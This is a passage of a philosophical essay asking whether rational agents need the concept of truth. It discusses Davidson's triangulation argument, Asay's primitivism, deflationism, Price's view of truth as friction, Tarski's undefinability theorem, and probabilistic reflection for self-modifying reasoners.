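Plantinga also describes a creature whose errors are more systematic. It thinks everything is conscious, and all its beliefs are of the form "that conscious tree has ripe fruit". If trees aren't conscious, every such belief is strictly false, but the creature still finds the fruit because its beliefs vary with where the fruit is. Selection could leave the mistake about consciousness in place indefinitely, but a creature whose beliefs stopped varying with the fruit's location would soon go hungry.

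## Belief and the concept of truth

Being right about the path helps Chrysippus' dog even if it never thinks about truth, and natural selection can favour dogs that tend to be right. Some philosophers would object to this description because they hold that having beliefs requires having the concept of truth. If they are right, any agent that needs truth-evaluable beliefs already has the concept.

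### Belief as aiming at truth

In 1970 the English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that beliefs aim at truth. He meant partly that to believe something is to believe that it is true. He also used the idea to explain why nobody can believe something just by deciding to. Someone who could do this would know that she could acquire the belief whether or not it was true, so she could hardly regard it as her view of how things are.

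"Aim" is a metaphor, because beliefs don't want anything. David Velleman, an American philosopher, explained it by comparing belief with assuming and imagining. A detective may assume for the sake of argument that the butler is guilty, and a child may imagine that she is an elephant. Both treat a claim as true for a while, and Velleman thought imagining could move the child to act much as a belief would. Belief differs because it is regulated for truth, which means that the believer tends to form it when the evidence supports it and drop it when the evidence goes against it. She may do this deliberately, or mechanisms she knows nothing about may do it for her. Asay (2021), in *Primitivism about Truth*, likewise describes a belief as a mental representation "whose aim is the truth", and counts this among the signs that truth is one of our most basic concepts.

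Nishi Shah pointed out in 2003 that someone who asks whether to believe that a bridge is safe soon finds herself asking whether the bridge is safe. Assumptions are different, because an engineer deciding whether to assume that the bridge is unsafe may sensibly consider how bad a mistake would be. But if somebody offers her a fortune for believing that the bridge is safe, the offer gives her a reason to want the belief without helping her decide whether the bridge will hold. Blaise Pascal, who thought that people had everything to gain by believing in God, saw this difficulty and advised unbelievers to start going to mass and let belief follow.

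Williams, Velleman and Shah were not trying to prove that every rational agent has a concept of truth, but their claims suggest an argument for it:

1. A state is a belief only if something regulates it for truth.
2. Anyone who considers whether to believe p has to settle this by considering whether p.
3. The reason is that to think of a state as a belief is to think of it as correct if and only if its content is true.
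4. So anyone who considers what to believe has the concept of truth.
5. Every sufficiently rational agent considers what to believe.
6. So every sufficiently rational agent has the concept of truth.

Premise 1 doesn't bring in the concept of truth, because regulation can work without it. A dog stops expecting food when it sees an empty bowl, and it needs only its eyes and memory to do so.

Shah's case for premise 3 starts from wishful thinking. A father may believe that his son is innocent partly because he hopes so. This state would not be a belief if beliefs had to respond strictly to evidence. A looser requirement would allow it, but wouldn't explain why the father can't count his hopes as support when he openly asks himself whether to believe that his son is innocent. Shah concluded that the concept of belief, which the father uses when he asks this question, includes the standard of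 correctness.

This is plausible, but it makes step 4 apply only to those who already think about beliefs. If a dog looking up a tree considers anything, it considers whether the squirrel is up there. It starts with the kind of question that Shah's deliberators arrive at. That question is about a squirrel, not about belief or truth, so Shah's observation could equally suggest that people seldom need the concept of truth to make up their minds.

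The argument then depends on premise 5, which is reasonable if rationality means being able to examine and correct one's own reasoning, but not if it means coherence or success. The ideal Bayesian reasoner, for example, applies its updating rule without ever considering what to believe.

### Beliefs that nothing can correct

An agent could also have states that guide its actions as beliefs do, although nothing regulates them for truth. Suppose a robot's makers want to keep it away from delicate equipment in a basement, so they write into its map that the basement is flooded. The robot uses this entry like any other. It plans routes around the basement and concludes that the boxes stored there are wet, but no sensor reading can change the entry.

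On Velleman's account, the robot doesn't believe that the basement is flooded. Philosophers who define beliefs by their role in inference and action would say that it does, and that its belief is false. Whether we call its state a belief makes no difference to what the robot does. A more useful question is whether a rational agent could have such a state.

The robot can have this entry and still be coherent, with credences and preferences that fit together perfectly, like those of the robot that was too afraid of the right-hand door to open it. It can also succeed at many tasks with a single entry of this kind, and this one protects the equipment. But the entry would cause trouble if somebody asked the robot to fetch a box or report how much water was in the building, and a robot whose whole map consisted of such entries would fail at nearly everything. Only an agent that examines its own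 reasons would have to give up even the single entry, because it would look for evidence for the entry and find none.

If an agent needs most of its states to respond to the facts in order to succeed widely, that is because such states are useful, not because belief has an aim. An agent that examines its reasons already thinks of its own states as right or wrong, so it doesn't get the concept of truth from the aim of belief. A rule about what to call a "belief" doesn't show in either case that a rational agent needs the concept of truth.

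### Davidson's argument

Davidson's argument applies to every believer, including those that never consider what to believe. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds three premises in Davidson's 1982 essay "Rational Animals":

1. All propositional attitudes require a background of beliefs.
2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

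If these premises are true, only creatures with a language have propositional attitudes. Davidson thought that anyone who has the concept of belief also has the concept of *objective truth*, a way things are that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, because a belief can be true or false. Premise 2 would therefore show that believers need a concept of truth. Premise 3 affects only which creatures could have that concept.

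Few people object to premise 1. Someone who fears that it will rain must have some beliefs about rain, for example that it makes things wet. Otherwise it is hard to see why her fear would count as a fear of rain.

Davidson supported premise 2 by appealing to surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you reach in and find nothing. If you are surprised, you come to believe that your earlier belief was false. You then have the idea of a reality that may not match your beliefs. Davidson thought that such surprise requires the concept of belief.

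The example shows that someone who is surprised in Davidson's sense has the concept, but not that every believer can be surprised in that sense. You could reach into your pocket, stop believing that there is a coin in it, and look elsewhere without thinking about your earlier belief. In Ludwig's example, a walker thinks he sees a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later he is closer and sees only a small withered tree there. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, but they can't both be true if men don't turn into trees and two objects can't be in the same place at once. To be consistent, the walker has to give up one of the beliefs, but as Ludwig notes, he doesn't need the concept of belief to do so.

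### Triangulation

Davidson supported premise 3 with an analogy from surveying. Someone who could never move might see which direction a tree is in but could not work out how far away it is. Someone who can move can look at the tree from two places, measure the line between them and the angle to the tree at each end, and calculate the distance. Davidson thought that a solitary creature is similarly unable to make sense of the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be. It needs a second point of view on the same object, which has to come from another creature, and language links the two points of view as the measured line links the surveyor's two positions.

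Davidson first offered this as an analogy rather than a proof, but later treated its conclusion as established. On Ludwig's reconstruction of the reasoning, a creature can have a concept only if it has some use for it in its experience. People who talk to each other have a use for the concept of error. Suppose a friend points at a hedgehog and says "rabbit". You could decide that she uses this word for hedgehogs. But if she has always used it for rabbits before, and a bush hides the animal's head from her, it makes more sense to think that she is mistaken. Davidson further claims that creatures without a language have no such use for the concept.

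Ludwig gives two reasons to doubt this claim. First, a single thinker also has more than one point of view, because he sees things at different times. If the walker on the hillside has the concept of a false belief, he can obviously use it to explain why he expected to meet a man. Second, creatures may be able to recognise each other's mistakes without talking. People recognise dogs' mistakes, as in the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that barks up the wrong tree because it thinks the squirrel is there. Davidson could reply that a dog has no such thoughts, but he would then be assuming what he was trying to prove.

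Davidson's claim about communication is also stronger than his argument supports. Whether someone has a concept depends on what she can do with it, not on how she acquired it. If she would use the concept of error correctly on meeting another speaker, she already has that ability before they meet. So even if the concept of error were useful only in conversation, it would follow at most that thinkers must be able to talk to others, not that they must have done so.

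### How much the concept of belief includes

The plausibility of premises 2 and 3 depends on what "the concept of belief" means, and critics have used this against Davidson. Including more in the concept makes it harder to accept that every believer has it, while including less makes it harder to accept that having the concept requires language.

| What the concept includes | Does having beliefs require it? | Does it require language? |
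| --- | --- | --- |
| A theory of how truth applies to claims | no, because most people have none | almost certainly |
| An understanding of other people's false beliefs | no, if three-year-olds lack it | no, if infants have it |
| The ability to credit others with beliefs, though not necessarily false ones | no clear reason to think so | unknown |
| The appearance–reality distinction | disputed | apparently not |

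The second row is a problem for Davidson whichever way the experiments turn out. Children of two and three talk about where their toys are and what they want, and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs, but they usually fail the standard false-belief task. If the task is a good test of the concept, these children have beliefs without the concept, and premise 2 is false. Some psychologists think the task is too hard for other reasons and that infants show an understanding of false belief in simpler tests. If these psychologists are right, infants have the concept before they can speak, and premise 3 is false.

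Davidson probably had the appearance–reality distinction in mind. His coin example requires nothing more, and two speakers can compare their views of an object without a full theory of each other's minds. But infants and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations, in experiments described in a later section. If this is surprise in Davidson's sense, creatures without language have the concept, and premise 3 fails on this reading too.

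Davidson could deny that looking longer shows surprise in his sense. A creature may look longer because what it sees doesn't match what it expected, and it could register the mismatch without thinking that its expectation was false. A thermostat also responds to a mismatch. This reply is fair and protects premise 3, but it makes premise 2 harder to believe. If a creature can expect two toys behind a screen, see only one, and revise its expectation without ever thinking that it was wrong, it seems to have something very like a belief without the concept of belief.

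Tyler Burge, an American philosopher of mind, objected to premise 2 more directly in his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*. He argued that Davidson had confused representing an objective world with representing that the world is objective. Perception shows how a creature can do the first without the second. A disc ten centimetres wide takes up an angle of about 5.7 degrees in the view of an animal one metre away, and half that at two metres. Many animals nevertheless respond to the disc as the same size at both distances, because their visual systems correct for distance. They register the size of the disc rather than the size of its image in the eye, and they can get its size wrong if they misjudge the distance. They can do all this without thinking that the disc has a size whether or not they see it correctly.

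A defender of Davidson can answer that perceiving is not believing. A perception of a disc doesn't combine with other states as widely as the belief that there is a disc on the table. But this doesn't explain why a state that does combine widely should require a concept of objectivity when perception doesn't. If an animal can see a disc's size, remember it, and use the memory to choose between two holes, its state is about the world and can be mistaken.

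### The best defence of Davidson

Claudine Verheggen gives a more powerful version of the argument in a book she wrote with Robert Myers. She connects Davidson's point about error with his second use of triangulation, which was to explain how thoughts come to be about anything. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, explains her argument sympathetically before criticising it.

Every response has many causes. When someone sees a cow and thinks "cow", the causes of her thought include the light reaching her eyes, the cow, and the cow's parents. Something has to make the thought about the cow rather than the light or the parents. Davidson suggested looking for the point where the causes of two people's responses meet. If both people respond to a cow and to each other's responses, the two causal chains cross at the cow.

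This is not enough by itself, because two people usually share many causes. When two people cry out at the same television news, their shared causes include the screen, the signal in the cable and the studio. The nearest may be the light in front of the screen, which neither is thinking about. Verheggen accepts that merely adding a second creature doesn't help. Two lions stalking the same gazelle are no better off in this respect than one.

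In her view, only thinkers themselves can settle what their thoughts are about, by treating some of the causes of those thoughts as the same and others as different. To do this, they must distinguish getting it right from getting it wrong, which a solitary creature can't do objectively. Suppose such a creature finds berries on a bush and later comes to a bush that has none. She might conclude that this is the same bush and she was wrong to expect berries, or that she took a wrong turn and this is another bush. Whichever she chooses will seem right to her, and nothing else counts for or against it. If a companion disagrees, the two have to settle the question between them, and neither can make an answer right just by choosing it.

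This version answers the earlier objections together. Critics said that a lone thinker can discover her own mistakes, but Verheggen replies that this assumes her thoughts have definite content, which they cannot have if she is alone. If critics say instead that causes can fix the content of thoughts without conversation, Verheggen replies that this leaves out the concept of error, which is needed to settle which causes matter.

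Ludwig objects that the story of the bush is unfair to the solitary creature. If she can wonder whether this is the same bush, she can already think. If she can't, it is unclear how a companion could disagree with her. And her choices do have consequences she doesn't control. If she decides she took a wrong turn and goes back to look for the other bush, she may find that there isn't one.

Ludwig then compares the two cases directly. In the first, sand, seawater and coconuts on a desert island come together by a fantastic accident to form an exact physical copy of you, whom he calls Robin. She has never met anyone, but she behaves just as you would if you had woken up there. She builds a shelter and looks for berries. When a bush turns out to be empty, she mutters that it must be the same bush because it is next to a rock shaped like a duck's head. If a ship came, she would greet the crew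 in what sounded like English. In the second case, another Robin appears on a different island, as does Friday, a copy of your best friend. They meet one day and later argue about whether they have been to a certain bush before.

Verheggen would have to say that the pair's behaviour settles what they are thinking about while the solitary Robin's does not. But suppose a strange interpretation fits everything the solitary Robin does, such as one on which her word "bush" refers to the seed each bush grew from. If this works for her, a similar interpretation should work for Friday. When the two argue about whether this is the same bush as last week, we can take both to be arguing about whether it grew from the same seed. They would say the same things on either interpretation, so adding a second speaker has not ruled out the strange one. Either the solitary Robin's behaviour was enough to fix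 her thoughts, or the pair's behaviour is not enough either.

Ludwig doesn't prove that strange interpretations will always fit together in this way, but a defender of Davidson would have to explain why the meeting rules them out. The behavior of the animals that correct for distance also suggests that a single creature's responses can rule out some of these interpretations. If an animal responds the same way when the image in its eye shrinks, but differently when the disc shrinks, it is not responding to the size of the image. This kind of test doesn't show whether an animal is responding to a bush or to the seed it grew from, but conversation doesn't obviously show that either.

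Ludwig also questions the assumption that facts we could describe without mentioning thoughts must determine what a creature is thinking. Davidson made this assumption because he held that meaning must be open to anyone who interprets a speaker, and that we can't separate a creature's thoughts from the meaning of its speech. But the second claim holds only if thought requires language, which the argument was supposed to prove. Someone could also accept the assumption because they expect science to explain thought in other terms, but this reason wasn't available to Davidson, who denied that such a reduction was possible.

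Davidson could concede that Robin has thoughts and still say that she has them only because she is able to speak and interpret, even though she has never done either. But Robin is a copy of an adult human being, so her case would show only that a creature with our abilities could have thoughts without company. It would not show that creatures without those abilities, such as dogs or bees, have no beliefs, so premise 2 would still need a separate argument for them.

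### Truth in every thought

Asay agrees with Davidson that every believer has the concept of truth, but he doesn't think having the concept requires language. He develops an idea from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who claimed that "I smell the scent of violets" and "it is true that I smell the scent of violets" have the same content. As Asay quotes him, Frege held that anyone who says anything about a thing is also predicating truth.

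Frege used this idea to argue that nobody can define truth. Suppose we define it as correspondence with the facts. To find out whether a claim is true, we would have to find out whether it corresponds to the facts. Frege thought that this means finding out whether it is true that it corresponds, and so we are back where we started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a good objection. Perhaps a claim corresponds to the facts if and only if it is true that it corresponds. But to check the correspondence, we need only look at the claim and the facts, and we don't first have to answer a question about truth. Asay also doubts the assumptions that Frege made about how people find things out. He keeps the idea that truth is part of every thought and gives a different argument for it:

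1. The thought that it is true that snow is white contains the concept of truth.
2. This is the same thought as the thought that snow is white.
3. So the thought that snow is white contains the concept of truth.
4. The same goes for every other thought that can be true or false.

Asay supports premise 2 by asking why the truth schema holds. We move from "snow is white" to "it is true that snow is white" and back without learning anything about snow or truth, as we should expect if the two sentences express one thought. He admits that claims can be equivalent without being the same. "Snow is white" and "snow is white and 2 = 2" are always true or false together, but the second adds some arithmetic. We can also see a difference between the thought that Lois Lane loves Superman and the thought that she loves Clark Kent. Asay challenges his opponents to find such a difference between thinking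 that snow is white and thinking that it is true that snow is white. A difference in length isn't enough, because learning a longer way of saying something need not give anyone a new thought.

Even if the thoughts are the same, premise 1 is open to question. A deflationist can agree that "it is true that" adds nothing, and conclude that neither thought contains the concept of truth. The sameness of the thoughts supports this conclusion as well as it supports Asay's. Asay answers that the word "true" sometimes makes a clear contribution. "To assert a thought is to present it as true" doesn't mean the same as "to assert a thought is to present it", since people also present thoughts as jokes or guesses. But this shows only that some thoughts, such as thoughts about assertion, contain the concept of truth, not that the thought that snow is white does.

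Asay argues against this middle position using his community of physicists with no word for truth. If the concept belonged only to thoughts about assertion and similar subjects, people who never had such thoughts would lack it, however good they were at physics. Asay finds this incredible, but it won't seem so to someone who thinks of the concept as a tool for special purposes. Wyatt, in *Is TRUTH primitive?*, accordingly calls Asay's main arguments inconclusive, though he takes the theory seriously.

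### White snow and "and"

Asay's other argument starts from the difference between the idea of white snow and the thought that snow is white. Both involve the concepts of snow and of white, but only the thought can be true or false. The thought must therefore involve something more, which Asay suggests is the concept of truth. On his view, truth is part of a thought's structure and not its subject matter. Asay thinks Frege was wrong to represent every thought as a statement that something is true, because the thought that Kermit is a frog is about Kermit and not about a claim.

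He compares truth to the concept we express with "and". The thought that snow is white and grass is green is about snow and grass, not about conjunction, but nobody could think it without being able to combine two claims. Someone can also think about conjunction directly, as a logic teacher does when explaining that a conjunction is true only if both its parts are. Similarly, truth is part of the structure of "snow is white" and part of the subject matter of "the sentence 'snow is white' is true".

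The contrast between thinking that snow is white and merely picturing white snow shows that a thought is more than a list of concepts. But we can describe the extra element without mentioning truth, since only the person who thinks that snow is white applies the concept of white to snow. Applying a concept to something produces a thought that is either true or false, depending on what the thing is like. It doesn't follow that the thinker needs a concept of truth to do this, just as a chess move can be legal or illegal without the concept of legality being part of the move.

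The comparison with "and" is also incomplete. We can tell whether someone has the concept of conjunction from how she reasons. If she thinks that the shop is open and that it sells milk, she can conclude that it sells milk, and she can have many other thoughts that don't involve conjunction. According to Asay, truth is part of every thought, so a thinker without the concept of truth would make no inferences at all. The concept therefore isn't tied to any particular inference, as conjunction is.

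Asay also argues that everything we do with thoughts seems to involve truth. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to imagine something is to pretend that it is true. He infers that no mind could accept some claims and reject others unless it registered the difference between true and false. Registering this difference could mean two things. A dog that expects food in one bowl and none in another registers the difference between food and no food. To register the difference between a true expectation and a false one, it would have to compare what it expected with what it found. Asay needs the dog to make this comparison to show that it grasps truth as the scout does, but having beliefs seems to require only that it distinguish food from no food.

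### A concept that comes cheap

Asay anticipates the complaint that his standard is too low. On his view, the concept of truth is the ability to think anything that can be true or false, so infants and many animals probably have it. He leaves it to psychologists to find out which creatures can think such thoughts. In this sense of "concept", every agent with beliefs that can be true or false has a concept of truth. But the claim then means only that every agent with such thoughts is able to have them, and we can't use it to find out what else the agent understands.

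The dog at the empty bowl has Asay's concept if it believed that there was food in the bowl, but it may still be unable to think that it was wrong, or to look twice next time because it might be wrong again. The lost scout could do both. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that assigns credences only to claims about the weather also has Asay's concept, but it has no credence about its own reliability.

There may be several stages between the dog and the scout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers has suggested that infants might represent other people's beliefs without having an explicit concept of truth that they could separate from these beliefs and use elsewhere. Asay himself allows for a distinction between having the concept of truth and mastering it, which may take practice and reflection. The original question then becomes one about mastery.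 Every believer may have the concept in Asay's sense, but whether a rational agent must also be able to think that it is wrong depends on what that ability would let it do.

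## What a truth predicate adds

An agent that believes the shop is open learns nothing more about the shop by thinking "it is true that the shop is open", whether or not Asay is right that the two thoughts are the same. A truth predicate is more useful when the agent has to reason about claims it can't list, its disagreements with other people, or its own reliability.

### Claims nobody can list

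Deflationists such as Horwich and the American logician W. V. Quine think people need the word "true" mainly in order to generalise. Suppose the juror who missed half the testimony trusts the witness completely. If she knew that the witness had made only two claims, that the shop closed at six and that the street was empty, she could agree by repeating them. But she doesn't know what the witness said. Without the word "true", she would have to say something like this:

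If the witness said that the shop closed at six, it closed at six; if the witness said that the street was empty, it was empty; and so on for every claim the witness could make.

Suppose someone wants to endorse all of a witness's testimony before she knows what the witness said. Without a truth predicate, she would have to assert "If the witness said there was a red van outside, then there was a red van outside" and a similar sentence for every other possible claim, and she would never finish. With a truth predicate, she can endorse all the testimony in six words, "Everything the witness said is true." When she later reads in the transcript that the witness reported a red van outside, she infers that this claim is true and then, by the truth schema, that there was a red van outside.

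Some generalisations are awkward to state without the word "true", even when the claims they cover are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who wonders whether most of the statements in a late-night infomercial are true. If there were ten statements, she would have to ask whether the first six hold, or the first five and the seventh, and so on through 210 combinations, to avoid using the word.

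A robot could get part of the benefit without generalising if its makers programmed it to add every message from a weather station to its map. It would then rely on the station, but it couldn't consider whether the station was reliable. The juror, by contrast, can suppose that everything the witness said is true and find that the butler must then be innocent. If she learns that the street was crowded, contrary to the testimony, she can conclude that not everything the witness said is true and wonder what else is wrong. To do this, she needs a single thought about all the testimony, which she can accept, reject or suppose.

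An agent with few possible beliefs could use a list instead of a truth predicate. For example, a Bayesian reasoner whose credences concern only 20 claims about the weather can express its trust in a forecaster in 20 clauses, one for each claim. Lists fail for agents that can form new claims without limit and that learn from sources they can't check in advance.

### Generalising without the word

In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that we could generalise over claims directly:

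> For all p, if the witness said that p, then p.

This sentence does not contain the word "true". The usual objection is that it makes no sense in English. If we read it as "for every claim, if the witness made it, then it", it is incomplete, and the obvious fix is to add "is true". Ramsey's defenders reply that "p" stands in for a whole sentence, not a name, and that logicians can give exact rules for such variables even if English has none. A close English paraphrase is "however the witness says things are, that is how they are".

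Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap argued in 1975 that English already has the variable Ramsey needed. In "Mary left because she was tired", the pronoun "she" stands in for "Mary". If somebody says that the bridge has collapsed and a listener replies "If that is true, we'll be late", on their theory "that is true" stands in for "the bridge has collapsed". They call such an expression a *prosentence*. The juror's claim becomes "for anything at all, if the witness said that it is true, then it is true", where "it is true" works like Ramsey's "p". On this theory, "true" is only part of a prosentence and doesn't describe anything.

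But people also use "true" like an ordinary adjective. If Ann's remark is surprising and Ann's remark is true, then some true remark is surprising. This looks as simple as inferring "some fast car is red" from "this car is red and fast", but Grover, Camp and Belnap have to rewrite the sentences before they can explain why the inference works.

Whichever analysis of English is right, an agent could generalise in Ramsey's way without ever using a word like "true". It could easily define one, though, by calling a statement true if and only if, for some p, the statement says that p, and p. Such an agent already has the ability that a truth predicate provides, so these substitutes show only that an agent can do without the word.

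### Speakers who merely voice opinions

Huw Price, an Australian philosopher, thinks that deflationists have overlooked what truth does in conversation. In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003) he distinguished three standards for assertions. For example, someone who says that a river is shallow may go wrong in three ways:

- She doesn't believe that it is shallow.
- She believes it, but her grounds are inadequate even by her own lights.
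- The river is not shallow, however sincere and careful she has been.

Price imagines speakers who recognise only the first two standards. They voice their beliefs much as diners tell a waiter what they would like, where one diner who asks for fish doesn't contradict another who asks for soup. If Ann says that the river is shallow and Ben says that it is deep, they notice that their opinions differ, and each may criticise the other for lying or carelessness. But if neither has been dishonest or careless, they have nothing to argue about. Price thinks the third standard provides the missing friction by making a difference of opinion count as somebody's error. This gives people a reason to argue, and argument often helps them find better beliefs.

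Price's target was Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist who held that aiming at truth makes no practical difference beyond aiming at justification. Price (2026) recalls presenting the original paper at a workshop with Rorty in 1999. Knowles (2026) notes in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism* that the two share many core commitments. Neither thinks truth is a deep property that needs a theory. In more recent work, Price describes the truth norm as coordinating speakers and calls his view of truth "resolutely expressivist", meaning that he explains what people do when they call claims true instead of looking for a property that the word describes.

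Price's third standard is independent of the deflationists' device. His speakers could adopt the word "true" to generalise. Ben could then say that everything Ann said is true, meaning only that he shares all her opinions, whatever they are. Conversely, the rule "if the river isn't shallow, it is wrong to say that it is" doesn't contain the word "true".

Such speakers could be rational. Each could have coherent credences, respond to evidence and succeed at many tasks. They could even learn from each other. If people who share Ann's opinions about rivers tend to get across them, Ben can treat her saying that a river is shallow as evidence that it is, as he might treat footprints on the far bank. If he and Ann have to carry a boat across together, they have a practical reason to settle whether it is shallow. But they lack the habit of arguing before anyone knows whether the answer will matter.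 A community with that habit would probably correct more of its mistakes, so the norm is useful, but it isn't irrational to lack it.

It is also unclear how much these speakers fail to understand. Suppose Ann wades into the river and finds herself up to her neck. If she thinks she was wrong about the river, she distinguishes appearance from reality in her own case. Since she also knows that Ben has opinions about the river, she could easily work out that he can be wrong too, so she lacks only the practice of holding people accountable for being wrong. But if she can only note that her opinion has changed, she lacks the distinction altogether, even for her own opinions.

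A solitary agent doesn't need a norm for settling disagreements with others, but it may still need to distinguish being justified from being right. A hermit with good evidence that the ice will hold might check it again because good evidence can mislead. Price has since discussed how his view relates to Davidson's triangulation argument, according to which having the thought that good evidence can mislead would depend on other people. But Ludwig's objection to Davidson also applies here, since the hermit can compare what he thought yesterday with what he finds today.

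### The liar

When agents turn a truth predicate on their own claims, logic limits what they can have. The trouble comes from sentences such as this one, which we can call L:

> L is not true.

The liar sentence, L, is "L is not true." If L is true, then things are as L states, so L is not true. If L is not true, then things are again as L states, so L is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, using only ordinary logic and the truth schema for L.

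A version of L can be built even without the word "this" or the name "L". Logicians can assign a number to every sentence of a language, so that claims about numbers double as claims about sentences. If the language can describe basic arithmetic, then for any property it can express, the *diagonal lemma* gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own number has that property. If such a language could also express "is the number of a true sentence", it could express "is not the number of a true sentence", and applying the lemma to that property would produce a version of L.

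The Polish logician Alfred Tarski turned this into a theorem in the 1930s. As *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states it, no formula θ of arithmetic meets the condition that, for every sentence φ of arithmetic,

> θ(the number of φ) holds if and only if φ holds.

A consistent reasoner that uses classical logic therefore can't define truth for its whole language within that language, if the language can describe its own sentences. The theorem doesn't affect the scout, who only needs to think that he took a wrong turn. It also allows partial truth predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains that arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences up to a fixed level of complexity. An agent can also add a new truth predicate that covers all its old claims but not claims that contain the predicate itself. Tarski's solution was to build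 languages in layers like this, each with a truth predicate for the layers below.

The logician Vann McGee showed in 1992 that rejecting only the instances of the truth schema that cause contradictions isn't a usable rule for keeping one truth predicate for everything. There are uncountably many ways to keep as many instances as possible without contradiction, and some of them imply false claims about numbers, even though each instance looks harmless.

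The theorem also has a consequence for the ideal Bayesian reasoners considered in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, who give every arithmetical truth a credence of 1 and every arithmetical falsehood a credence of 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define these credences, then "has a credence of 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski showed to be impossible. So no program could compute the credences, or even approximate them to any desired precision.

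### Why one's own arithmetic is consistent

A reasoner can still use a layered truth predicate to learn something important about its own reasoning. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. One of its principles is *induction*: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Kurt Gödel proved that if these axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency.

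A reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic can add a predicate for truth in arithmetic, together with every instance of the truth schema for arithmetical sentences. These additions prove nothing new about numbers and little about truth. The reasoner can show of any particular sentence that either it or its negation is true, but not that this holds for all sentences, because a proof can use only finitely many instances, and these don't constrain how the predicate applies to the remaining sentences. This is awkward for Horwich, who explains the concept of truth by a disposition to accept the instances, because somebody could accept each one and still lack the general principle.

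A *compositional* theory states such principles outright. The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not. A conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are, and "every number is F" is true if and only if every instance is. These axioms alone still prove nothing new about numbers. But if the reasoner may also apply induction to properties defined with the word "true", it can argue as follows:

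1. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true.
2. The rules of logic never lead from truths to a falsehood.
3. Suppose some proof from the axioms ended in a falsehood. Then there would be a shortest such proof. Its last line would either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines. Each earlier line ends a shorter proof, so it is true. The last line would then be true as well, which contradicts the assumption.
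4. So everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true. "0 = 1" is not true, so Peano arithmetic doesn't prove it and is therefore consistent.

Step 3 depends on the extended form of induction, which *Strong and Weak Truth Principles* (Wcisło and Łełyk) states as the requirement that any nonempty set of numbers definable with the truth predicate has a least member. Without it, the reasoner couldn't assume that there was a shortest bad proof. The compositional axioms alone even allow interpretations in which an enormously long sentence of the form "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …" counts as true although each "0 ≠ 0" in it is false.

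Several logicians, including Stewart Shapiro, have used this result against deflationism. They argue that if there is as little to truth as deflationists say, adding the word "true" shouldn't let us prove new facts about numbers. Hartry Field replied that the new facts come from induction, which we accept for any property we can express. This dispute matters little for an agent, since the principles of truth and induction together let it reach a conclusion it couldn't reach before.

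The reasoner could also reach the same result without a truth predicate. It could add the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, or add a separate axiom for each sentence, saying that if Peano arithmetic proves that p, then p. But to say in one sentence that everything it can prove is so, it needs a way to generalise over claims, as the juror did.

The proof shouldn't reassure anyone who seriously doubts Peano arithmetic, since it uses all the axioms in question. If they were inconsistent, the larger theory would be too, and would prove anything. The larger theory also can't prove its own consistency. The reasoner would need another truth predicate to prove that, and so on without end.

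A truth predicate can also save time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the compositional axioms still prove nothing new about numbers if we add the claim that all of arithmetic's induction axioms are true. But some theorems then have vastly shorter proofs than any in Peano arithmetic. This theory might therefore help a reasoner with limited time a lot, even though a reasoner with unlimited time would gain no new arithmetic from it.

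### Credences about one's own credences

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that credences partly avoid Tarski's limit. They did this work around a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. According to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a function for the credences of the agent that uses it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that they were interested in programs that rewrite themselves. A mathematical system can only prove the soundness of weaker systems, so a program that insisted on such proofs might have to trust less mathematics with each rewriting.

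The agent in their theory has coherent credences, written P, about every sentence of a language that includes a symbol for P, so it has credences about its own credences. Ideally, it would know these exactly, so that whenever its credence in a claim lay within some range, endpoints included, it would be certain that it did. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* shows why this is impossible, with a sentence G equivalent to "my credence in G is less than 1". If the agent's credence in G is 1, it is certain of this, so it is certain that G is false and its credence in G must be 0. If its credence is less than 1, it is certain of that, so it is certain that G is true and its credence must be 1.

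Christiano and his co-authors therefore asked for slightly less:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The outer P is the agent's credence, and the inner one is the agent's own symbol for it. The agent is certain of every open range that contains its credence, such as "between 0.2999 and 0.3001", but it needn't be certain of the exact number. A sentence S that is equivalent to "my credence in S is less than 0.3" then causes no contradiction:

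| Credence in S | What the agent is certain of | Credence in S that this requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.3 | its credence is above 0.3, so S is false | 0 |
| below 0.3 | its credence is below 0.3, so S is true | 1 |
| exactly 0.3 | its credence is as close to 0.3 as you like | 0.3 |

Only the last row is stable. There, the agent is certain that its credence in S is almost exactly 0.3, and it has a credence of 0.3 that the value is very slightly below 0.3.

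The proof that such an agent is possible starts by identifying, for each coherent set of credences, what an agent would have to be certain of to describe that set correctly. Other sets of credences will contain these certainties. A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one set contains the certainties needed to describe itself correctly. The proof doesn't show how to compute that set.

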